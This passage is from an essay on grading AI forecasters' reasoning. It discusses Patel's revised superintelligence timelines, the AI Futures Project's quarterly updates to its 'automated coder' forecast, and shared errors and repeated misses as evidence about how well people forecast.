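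Patel revised his views publicly and by a large amount, though perhaps late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that many of that autumn's revisions looked like "people fixing their failure to update previously", and asks what those people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. Someone who expected METR's conclusion shouldn't have changed their view much on reading it. The complaint is less fair to Patel than to someone who relied on METR alone, since he says his views shifted over three months and some of his other evidence dated only from September.

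Regular revisions make such delays easier to spot. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), part of a planned quarterly series, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. The group defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A forecaster who reports every quarter can't wait for a dramatic event before admitting a change, and readers can see whether the revisions go in both directions.

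A good grade for Patel's revision doesn't show that superintelligence will arrive by 2030, and it doesn't apply to his p(doom). A sceptic who reads the same evidence and still predicts 2040 can earn an equally good grade by explaining which step of Patel's argument fails and what result in 2027 would change the sceptic's forecast.

### Shared errors and repeated outcomes

Careful people can all make the same mistake. The XPT's superforecasters had excellent records and wrote out their reasons, yet as a group they badly underestimated AI progress. Grading them individually might not have revealed the problem, because each could have given sensible reasons based on the same slow trend. The six checks work better on a group if the critic also asks how many members relied on the same past cases, read the same essays or saw one another's figures before choosing their own. The same question applies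 to ten careful researchers who are worried about AI and all learned the subject from one book.

Outcomes should also count where they repeat. One outcome is weak evidence of whether someone reasoned well, but a forecaster who keeps making the same error after many outcomes has ignored the results. People repeatedly forecast AI test scores, company revenue and minor accidents, so a long run of misses in one direction counts against a forecaster, however thoughtful the written reasons are. Human extinction from AI could happen only once, so a critic of someone's estimate of that risk has to find the fault in the reasons.
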